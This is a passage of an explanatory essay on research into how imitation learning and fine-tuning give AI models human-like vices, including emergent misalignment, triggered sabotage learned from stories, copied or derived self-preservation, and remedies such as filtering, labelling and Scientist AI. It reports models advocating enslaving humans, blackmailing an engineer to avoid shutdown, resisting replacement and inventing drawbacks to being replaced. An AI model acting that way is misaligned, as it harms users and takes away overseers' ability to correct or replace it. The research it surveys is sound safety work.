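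Resemblance can also depend on traits that nobody intended the assistant to have. In another experiment, the researchers left a blank for a university's name in each story and filled it in at the end, so that a helper might drink from a Yale mug or a Wichita State one. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of characters from the other universities 21.7%. It also moved towards the elite characters' moral views. When these characters argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of the model's answers to open questions did the same, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

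These results suggest that a courteous, knowledgeable official at the permit office who helps nearly everybody but occasionally asks for a bribe may be more dangerous to copy than a surly one, because the courteous official is much more like an AI assistant.

### One bad habit that brings others

A model trained on stories about sabotage learns roughly the vice they depict. But a narrow fault in the training data can also cause faults of other kinds. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) described this effect and gave it its name. "Misalignment" here means conduct that goes against what the developers intended, such as malicious advice or a wish to dominate people.

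In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained a security hole and didn't warn about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its outputs also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

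Comparison models trained on secure code did not show this effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The assistant wrote the same insecure code in both cases, but it was deceiving the user only when the user had not asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. They also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on earlier safety training.

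Other training data has produced the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by proposing a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

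These percentages depend heavily on the questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The format also matters, since the misaligned share rose when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of program code, which resembled the training data.

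Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the top-ranked ones. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", affected the misalignment most. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature responds to "quotes from morally questionable characters" in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars had apparently brought out a type of character that the model had learned from human writing.

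The damage is fairly easy to undo in these experiments. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment that came from insecure code by fine-tuning the model further on 200 harmless examples. This misalignment is also harder to cause than the conditional sabotage, since Betley and colleagues report that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure. One plausible reason is that the good examples contradict a generally malicious character but not a helper who turns nasty only after an insult, because nobody is rude in the good examples.

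### Selecting a character or extending a pattern

The persona selection model is Marks and colleagues' attempt to explain results of this sort. Given a question *x* and a training answer *y*, they ask what kind of character would say *y* in reply to *x*, and they predict that training on the pair will make the assistant more like that character. The simplest mathematical version treats each example as evidence about who the assistant is:

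P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(character) × P(*y* | *x*, character).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer would insert a security hole half the time, while an honest one would do so by accident 5% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After two answers the odds are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers are equally likely to supply it, so the odds stay the same. This reproduces the difference between Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models and the comparison models whose users had asked for the holes. Real fine-tuning is messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the theory is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

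As further support for the theory, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. They also cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before fine-tuning, when it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues argue that the theory is consistent even with inhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, because an author who can't do arithmetic will write characters who can't do it either.

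They leave open whether the assistant's character explains everything that a model does. In one of their tests, the model continued a user's message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model underneath it gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

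*Story Imprinting* raises two further difficulties. A story about Marco and Mai at a desk doesn't show the assistant's own conduct, so it provides no direct evidence about who the assistant is. The quirks were also arbitrary, and pretraining is unlikely to have taught the model a character who talks about bees when told not to do something, so fine-tuning could hardly have selected one.

The paper instead proposes that fine-tuning links harmful advice to the internal state the model is in when a helper in a story has just been insulted. An insult from a real user puts the model in a similar state, so it gives harmful advice then too. How much of the behaviour carries over depends on how similar the two states are, which would explain why helpful characters have more influence on a helpful assistant. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have significantly more influence than stories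 about humans. This result fits poorly with the view that a model learns mainly from characters it represents as the same kind of thing as its assistant.

The two accounts may be compatible. Stories could change the model's predictions about helpful characters in general, including the assistant. Fine-tuning would then change the characters as well as select among them. The difference between selecting a character and changing one affects what developers should look for. If bad data selects a bad character, the assistant should behave badly in many settings, and a feature like the toxic persona may reveal the problem. If bad data attaches a single vice to a good character, the assistant will behave well until something triggers the vice. The assistant in the sabotage experiment kept identifying itself as an AI and stayed helpful until somebody insulted it.

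### Invented data and ordinary text

Nearly all of this evidence about fine-tuning comes from data that researchers built to produce an effect. Language models wrote the sabotage stories, the bad advice and most of the insecure code. These datasets are small and uniform, whereas pretraining data mixes stories with everything else people write. Of the main results above, only TruthfulQA measured conduct that models had picked up from ordinary text without anyone intending it, and its questions were chosen to draw out wrong answers.

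Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the link to human writing directly. They reproduced emergent misalignment in four freely available models, at rates between about 17% and 35%, and then identified the internal features involved. Strengthening one of these features in an otherwise well-behaved model raised the rate to 62%. To find out where such features come from, they searched a million web documents for those that activated them most, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

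The researchers then fine-tuned models on those documents, which did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did cause it. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the examples, or the phrasing of model-written text, contributes a great deal to the misalignment. Training on text about villains seems to make a model able to play one, but something else is needed for the assistant to do so.

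This seems to conflict with *Story Imprinting*, in which stories about people did change the assistant. One possible explanation, based on the affinity effect, is that a villain bent on domination has little influence on a polite assistant because the two are so unlike. But the experiments also used different kinds of text. A model wrote the sabotage stories, and thousands of them followed the same plan, while the web documents were varied and written by people. Neither experiment can show which difference was responsible for the conflicting results.

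Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that natural data has a weaker effect. Incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Mixing in other data can also weaken the influence of stories. In *Story Imprinting*, quirks passed to a pretrained model much more weakly when the stories were part of a mixture that resembled pretraining data, although simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chat data.

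Fine-tuning an assistant on a company's own customer-service transcripts would come closer to the conditions of the sabotage experiment than pretraining does. The demonstrators are helpful professionals, the format is a conversation, and any mistreatment of rude customers is likely to be rare. The transcripts would be human-written and varied, which should weaken the effect, but the sabotage experiment produced it with only 100 bad examples in 6,000. Removing every transcript with openly abusive staff would still leave those in which a friendly employee quietly gave a rude customer bad advice.

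## Whether an imitator takes over human goals

An assistant can pick up a habit, such as giving rude users bad advice, without having any goal of its own. In 2023 Russell argued that a model trained on human text may also take on the goals of the people who wrote it. This would be more serious than copying habits, because a machine with a goal can look for ways to achieve it that nobody in the training text tried.

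### From human words to human goals

Russell made the argument most fully in written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023). Every word a person writes is a decision, and a language model learns to imitate those decisions. People usually make them to achieve some larger goal, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. Russell expects a model to learn a "mode" of writing for each goal, much as a multilingual model learns a mode for each language even though its training text mixes them. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to produce words that achieve its goal.

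Russell's example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but the chatbot kept returning to love. The modes can also conflict, so a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Russell later added, in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) to a Senate forum, that nobody can determine what a model's human-like objectives are or when something might activate them.

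The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model that predicts goal-directed words is also pursuing the goal. Sydney's persistence doesn't prove that it had a goal, because another declaration of love is a likely continuation of a conversation that already contains several, whether or not the model is trying to achieve anything. A change of tactics when one approach failed would have been better evidence, for example if Sydney had dropped the subject of love and tried to win Roose's trust in some other way.

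### Painting a wall and drinking coffee

In a talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell said that if a model does take on human goals, whether it will want what people want depends on the kind of goal. Some goals are common, meaning that they are satisfied whoever achieves them. If Russell wants a wall painted, he is happy when a robot paints it. Limiting climate change is also a common goal. Other goals are indexical, meaning that they are tied to the one who holds them, like the owner's wish for a morning coffee in Russell's earlier example.

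An indexical goal refers to whoever holds it, as in "I want to drink coffee". A helpful machine tries to get the person coffee, whereas a machine that copies the goal tries to drink coffee itself. Training on human text makes this mistake easy, because people write "I want" and a model learns to continue the sentence in the first person.

Russell's examples of indexical goals include wanting coffee and wanting to become ruler of the universe. A robot that wants coffee is only a nuisance, but a person and a machine can't both rule the universe. He warned that the harm from such goals grows without limit as systems become more capable, and concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment." He made the same distinction in his Senate evidence, where he allowed that a model might pursue human-like goals on behalf of people, but not on its own behalf. A machine that had copied the permit official's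 wish for money, and not just the bribery, might commit fraud if someone put it in charge of the accounts.

Russell's distinction doesn't cover every bad goal. He describes common goals as ones that make everyone happy, but some goals are satisfied no matter who achieves them and still make other people miserable. A person who wants a minority driven out of town may not care who does it. A machine that copied this goal would be dangerous even though the goal isn't about benefiting the machine. Removing every indexical goal from an imitator would therefore leave much of the problem of malicious demonstrators unsolved.

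### Two routes to self-preservation

Nearly everyone has the indexical goal of staying alive. A machine could copy this goal from people, who fear death and often write about it, as Russell assumes in his recent warnings. It could also derive the goal from another goal, as in his older argument about the robot that fetches coffee.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names reward maximisation and imitation of humans as two principal ways dangerous goals could emerge, but its main reason for expecting self-preservation is that survival is useful for almost any other goal. It also mentions that people might deliberately give a machine the goal of self-preservation, either because they would welcome AI replacing humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

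Several of the same researchers now give imitation a larger role. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour the designers never specified. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the group, much of which works at the research organisation LawZero. The group considers it plausible that training a model to imitate what people write also leads it to imitate human drives. They think later training on people's ratings makes this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the rater.

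The remedy depends on whether the model copied the drive to survive or derived it. If the model copied the drive, removing text about survival from its training data should weaken the drive. The drive should also be strongest in situations that resemble human ones, such as a worker facing dismissal. If the model derived the drive, filtering will help much less, because the model can still infer that shutdown would leave its task unfinished. But a derived drive should disappear when someone else will finish the task equally well, as long as the task is a common goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to get a wall painted has no reason to resist being replaced by a better painter.

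### A predictor with no aims of its own

Bengio and colleagues propose to block both routes with a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, learns from human text to estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than to continue the text.

Software first converts the text into records of who said what. If the permit official once wrote "I must keep this job", the training data would state that the official wrote those words on a certain date. The data use plain factual statements only for things like measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth is unknown. The Predictor then has to explain the records. It must consider the hypothesis that the official's claim is true, and it can consider others, such as that the official has fees to pay. A goal that somebody expresses therefore becomes evidence about that person, and the Predictor is not trained to express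 the goal as its own.

Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers use a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. Training therefore does not favour a version that steers events to make its forecasts come true. Once the Predictor is in use, separate code uses it to estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

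Suppose someone asks the Predictor whether the official will demand a bribe when no witness is present. Given the permit office's records, it should put the probability at about 80%. A behaviour clone learns the same figure from those records, but acts on it by demanding the bribe.

The safety argument also has a mathematical part. Training could by chance produce a Predictor that gives false reassurance about harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

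P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

When possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, because the paper argues that *C* and *R* are small but does not measure them. It argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would rarely produce. *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful outcomes.

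The proposal is still far from a working system. The paper lists what the conversion software must do but gives no finished method for building it. It also assumes that factual explanations will prevail over imitation in subjects where few statements are directly verified, and says this needs testing. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or deliberate misuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a person could misuse a predictor by asking what to do next to achieve a goal, reporting the result and asking again, which turns the predictor into an agent. The design therefore addresses the worry about emulating bad people much better than the worry about helping them.

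### The case that imitation is safe

Michael Cohen, one of Bengio's co-authors, has also argued that ordinary imitation is much less dangerous than many researchers fear. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A machine that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator is unlikely to do.

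The argument is stronger than it may look, because it only needs the people in the data to be recognisably human, not good. It also puts the burden of proof on those who expect an imitator to cause human extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, and most failures would make it clumsy or incoherent. To cause extinction, it would have to fail in a way that made it far more effective than any person who has ever lived.

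Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that this could happen. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that a system that can simulate human planning must be able to plan, and that its internal planner might conclude that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the kind of planning people do, which is often a bit lazy and doesn't involve seizing the world's resources. They add that a plan worked out inside the imitator has no effect unless something carries it out.

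Another argument is that a hidden planner could imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner's only useful work during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. They write that "a rock could do that", so training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this reply is inconclusive and depends on how engineers build the network.

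They also consider a model that treats its own output as a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues that story. A human author could describe such a takeover but could not write steps that would actually achieve it, so an imitator of that author could not either.

These replies address planners with ambitions beyond any human's, so they have less force against Russell, who is concerned with ordinary human ambitions. A model that imitates a swindler outputs the swindler's next move, and so carries out the swindler's plan. Russell could be right, and so could Cohen and Hutter, because an imitator might seek money and power as people do but gain no more of either than people have.

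The conclusion depends on the imitator being accurate. If, in every situation it meets, its probabilities differ from a person's by at most δ for any set of actions, then over *T* actions the probability of any particular disaster can exceed the person's by at most *T*δ. If δ is one in a million, the extra risk is at most 0.1% over 1,000 actions, but over a million actions the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, in which every error makes the disaster more likely, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason why all the errors should do so. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove a firmer result for an imitator that can ask its demonstrator what to do. They bound the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and show that the requests for help quickly become rarer.

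A second assumption concerns capability. Nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so history doesn't show how many people would do it if they could. An imitator that works much faster than a person and runs in millions of copies may have options that no person has had. Cohen and Hutter's observation that very few people would accept extinction still applies, but plenty of people have seized control of a country, and a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

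It also matters which humans the machine imitates. A few people would be glad to see AI replace humanity, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has learned to write like them too. A user can ask it to do so. The argument is strongest for an imitator of a few known, decent people doing ordinary work, and much weaker for a model that can imitate anyone.

### Whether restraint survives further training

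Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term from their conclusion, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The exclusion matters because today's assistants are no longer pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive model, and finds that keeping them close is an unreliable safeguard.

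A more hopeful view is that learning from people still strongly influences how a model behaves. Most people pursue their goals with scruples and some concern for others, and a model that learned to act from human examples may keep these limits as it becomes more capable. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, a researcher who expects future AI to be ruthless by default partly agreed, arguing that imitators are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. The researcher thinks the trouble starts when AI has to go far beyond what people already know.

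The researcher asked readers to imagine millions of models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to develop entire new sciences, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. To build on their discoveries, the models would have to keep updating their own networks, and something would have to determine which updates to keep. If the test is whether an idea gets results, each round makes the models better at getting results and leaves less of what they learned from human text. The researcher argued that eventually too little of the decency they had copied from humans would remain to matter.

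Others replied that people also learn from results without becoming ruthless. People set smaller goals and get better at achieving them, but often notice when success conflicts with something they care about. One participant thought that repeating character training as the model learns would more likely than not keep AI decent, but was less confident about systems far beyond human ability. Another doubted that human restraint was worth much, given how people have treated each other throughout history.

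Both sides took seriously the possibility that training for results could wear away the character a model had copied from humans. They disagreed about how quickly this would happen and whether developers could keep restoring that character. The computing power spent on reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much wears away, because this training can use a lot of power while changing the model relatively little. A better measure would be how much of the model's behaviour the training changes.

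### Telling a goal from talk about one

A chatbot that begs a user not to switch it off may only be repeating what characters in its training text say, so evidence of a goal has to come from the model's choices. A model that has a goal should favour the same outcome when the wording changes, and find another way to reach it when the experimenter blocks the first. It should also give something up to reach that outcome, as a person who wants coffee will go out in the rain to get some.

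Much of what models say about survival proves little by this standard. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that one set of prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and that more restrictive prompts reduced it in most. The paper concludes that the models were recombining human writing about survival and had no wish to live. The result also fits Russell's explanation, because he expects the conversation to switch goals on and off. An experiment that measures only language cannot show which explanation is right.

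Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked instead for inconsistent answers. They asked models whether to replace one AI system with another, and presented each case twice, once with the model as the system facing replacement and once with it as the proposed successor. If only performance affected the answer, a model would recommend the same system both times. Most of the 23 leading models tested let their role override performance in more than 40% of cases. These models invented drawbacks to switching when they were the existing system and dismissed those drawbacks when they were the successor.

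This is better evidence than a model's statements about itself, because a model can't pass just by denying that it wants to survive. It also fits the copied route better than the derived one, since a model whose only goal was good work would let a better successor replace it. The bias weakened when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model and grew when they described it as a competitor, as one might expect of a person whose job was at risk. However, the models were choosing in an imagined scenario and may have been playing the part of a threatened employee. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias, which suggests something closer to a human prejudice than a settled goal, since a system with a settled goal should normally use extra reasoning to pursue it better.

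Another experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), shows that a model can learn self-preservation from example answers and carry it into new situations. Researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it in 36 new scenarios, in conversations of up to eight turns. In one, the model worked at a university help desk that was moving accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note and not a sales pitch, but the model still recommended keeping itself available during the move. A comparison model learned from answers that gave practical reasons for keeping the system running but expressed no personal stake, and it showed less self-preservation. Because the researchers put the behaviour in the examples deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how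 much of it models pick up from ordinary text.

Other evidence points to the derived route. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which some leading models resisted shutdown when their tasks were incomplete. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such experiments, argues that this behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing a task competently, and that the experiments do not demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's. It reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, have suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may be partly responsible. The review also notes that experimenters often try to provoke the behaviour, for instance by leaving the model no acceptable alternative or telling it that shutdown is imminent. Such tests show what a model can do under pressure, but give little indication of how often it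 would do so in normal use.

A more decisive experiment would take one pretrained model, give copies of it different amounts of reinforcement learning, and try to replace each copy halfway through a task. In some trials the replacement would be certain to finish the task, and in others nobody would finish it. If the copies resisted only when the task would go unfinished, and resisted more with more reinforcement learning, that would suggest the model had derived the drive from its work. If even the copy with no reinforcement learning resisted a replacement that was certain to finish, human text would be the more likely source.

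## Changing what an imitator learns by filtering, labelling and giving reasons

If an imitator picks up bribery or sabotage from its training data, its developers can change the data without changing the training method. They can remove the bad examples, give them less weight, or label them. They can also add text that explains why good conduct is good. Each approach requires someone to judge which conduct is bad.

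### Removing bad demonstrations or making them count for less

Language-model developers routinely filter their pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, as well as plans for filters aimed at individual harms. The first two filters would not catch a swindler's polite letter.

A gentler option is to give each recorded action a weight, so that training maximises

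Σ *w*(*s*, *a*) log π(*a* | *s*).

A weight of 0 removes a record and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) describes a version in which a second network sets the weight by estimating how good each recorded action is. The network can learn to do this from a few recordings that people have identified as good, or from a few identified as bad.

The permit records contain 80 bribes in the 100 unwitnessed decisions and 20 in the 900 witnessed ones. If a filter removes 90% of the bribes in each group, only 1.1% of the remaining records involve a bribe. But the unwitnessed records still include 8 bribes and only 20 honest decisions, so a clone that samples its actions will ask for a bribe in 29% of unwitnessed cases. Giving every bribe a weight of 0.1 instead of removing any has the same effect. Filtering works worst where misconduct was the norm, because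 there are few honest examples to outweigh the misconduct the filter missed.

Weighting whole demonstrators by their estimated skill has a different weakness. If the office scores its staff by how many permits they issue, a corrupt official who works quickly will get a high weight. Even a low weight may not help, because counting all of the official's records a tenth as much leaves the ratio of bribes to honest decisions at 80 to 20. The clone's behaviour then changes only where other officials' records cover the same situations.

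Filters also remove text that a developer would want to keep. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier trained on about 253,000 web pages to distinguish harmful pages from harmless ones and from pages that only discuss a harmful topic. On a deliberately difficult test set, most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reports about harm. Russell hoped machines would learn from reports of this kind, such as a newspaper's investigation of bribery.

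### Using bad demonstrations as warnings

A recording of a driver running a red light is useful if the learner knows that it shows bad driving. Burnwal and colleagues start with a large mixed set of recordings, which all show competent behaviour but some of which are more dangerous than others, and a small set that people have labelled as unsafe. The labellers don't have to mark when a recording became unsafe.

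Their method, OSIL, first trains a cost model, which gives every action in every situation a number between 0 and 1. Adding up these numbers over a recording, with later actions counting slightly less, gives its total cost *C*. Training adjusts the model to raise

exp *C*(unsafe) / (exp *C*(unsafe) + exp *C*(mixed)),

which approaches 1 as the labelled recordings come to cost much more than the mixed ones. Steering round a bend appears in both sets and does not help to tell them apart, so the high costs should settle on actions such as running red lights. OSIL then trains a policy to minimise

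−Σ log π(*a* | *s*) + α × (expected future cost).

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second penalises actions that lead to high costs, and α grows when the policy's choices are more costly than the recorded ones. Other methods learn from recordings that people have ranked from worst to best, but OSIL needs only the one labelled group.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, in which a robot had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit or navigate without hitting hazards. Plain cloning of the mixed set performed the tasks well but unsafely. OSIL performed them about as well, and was about as safe as a comparison method with access to the true rewards and costs. When the researchers reduced the labelled recordings from 50 to 5 in one navigation task, the results gradually got worse because the smaller sets covered fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour.

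An office using this method would therefore need examples of every important kind of misconduct, because recordings of bribery would not teach a clone that backdating forms is wrong. The method also relies on the mixed set being better on average than the labelled one. If every clerk backdates forms, the habit is equally common in both sets and gets no extra penalty. The cost model could also pick up the wrong cue, just as a clone can, and penalise closed doors instead of bribes.

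### Whether a model needs to see bad text

Removing toxic text from a language model's training data can make the model worse at recognising toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose text was almost purely toxic. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic statements. It also produced more toxic text by default, but this tendency was easier to correct.

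The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100. "Steering" pushes a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
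| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap. In a toy network, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others. If toxicity overlaps with many harmless concepts, suppressing it also damages those concepts, whereas a model trained on plenty of toxic text can store toxicity more separately.

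The benefit has limits. Strong steering made the model trained with toxic data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again. Dishonesty is also harder to spot than toxic language. A model may learn from 4chan what an insult looks like, but to recognise a fraudulent invoice it would need to know something about the transaction.

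Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removing bad text with several ways of keeping the information in it. They measured how often attacks drew harmful answers from models with 1.7 billion parameters. All the models received safety training and then further training on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. With ordinary pretraining, 38.8% of attacks succeeded. Pretraining only on the safest text raised this to 43.8%, which they suggest was because the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material.

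Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages lowered the success rate to 33.6%. One original page displayed a postcard of a lynching with almost no comment, and the rewritten version was a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered the rate to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Every model had seemed almost perfectly safe before the mathematics training, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed these differences.

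### Marking bad text as bad

A developer can also leave bad text unchanged and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored pretraining text with a model of human preferences and trained a language model to predict each word given the score. The model learns π(*a* | *s*, mark) instead of π(*a* | *s*). If a developer marks every bribe in the permit records as bad and everything else as good, the clone learns that unwitnessed decisions marked bad always include a bribe and those marked good never do. The developer then runs the clone with the good mark.

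This marking reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten without harming the model's performance on other tasks, and it worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of this research, reports that marking consistently beat four alternatives, except that filtering did better on a programming test and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text held up better against attempts to provoke toxic output.

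Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure estimates how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible continuations, and discards the half where it is most likely. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 20.0% to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded, so the model apparently has to learn early to associate the marker with unsafe text.

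A model trained on examples labelled "good" or "bad" can still misbehave, because the label only selects which behaviour it imitates. Anyone who can switch the label to "bad" may get the bad behaviour back. The model also learns the classifier's mistakes, so if the classifier labelled a deceptive letter "good", the model will treat it as good too.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to make a model more selective before it trains on data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant, the researchers use documents that describe which traits the model should learn from later examples and which it should ignore. They tested this with openly risky advice mixed with harmless features such as writing style, and report that the model learned to be selective in this way, but only imperfectly.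 The approach also assumes that developers have some idea which later stage will contain the bad examples.

### Teaching an assistant why

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer research account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigate the cause and compare remedies.

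Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training mostly failed to correct the behaviour, rather than causing it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat. When the model acted as an agent with access to email, it fell back on its pretraining, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. The researchers think it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a blunter statement from the company, which blamed internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

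Stories about murderous computers are a different source of bad conduct from the bribe-taking official. Their authors may be decent people, and a filter that removed every record of human wrongdoing could leave the stories in place.

The evidence that models learned this misconduct from fiction is indirect. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, but it might have done so wherever the misconduct came from. When models chose blackmail, their output often included the argument that being shut down would stop them achieving their assigned goal. A model could have copied that argument from fiction or worked it out from the goal.

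Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of training data. The first three rows of the table give the average over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, all with Claude Sonnet 4. The last row comes from a separate experiment that measured only blackmail.

| Added training data | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that resist temptation in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
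| Responses that also reason about ethics | 22% | about 3% |
| "Difficult advice" conversations | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories | 65% | 19% |

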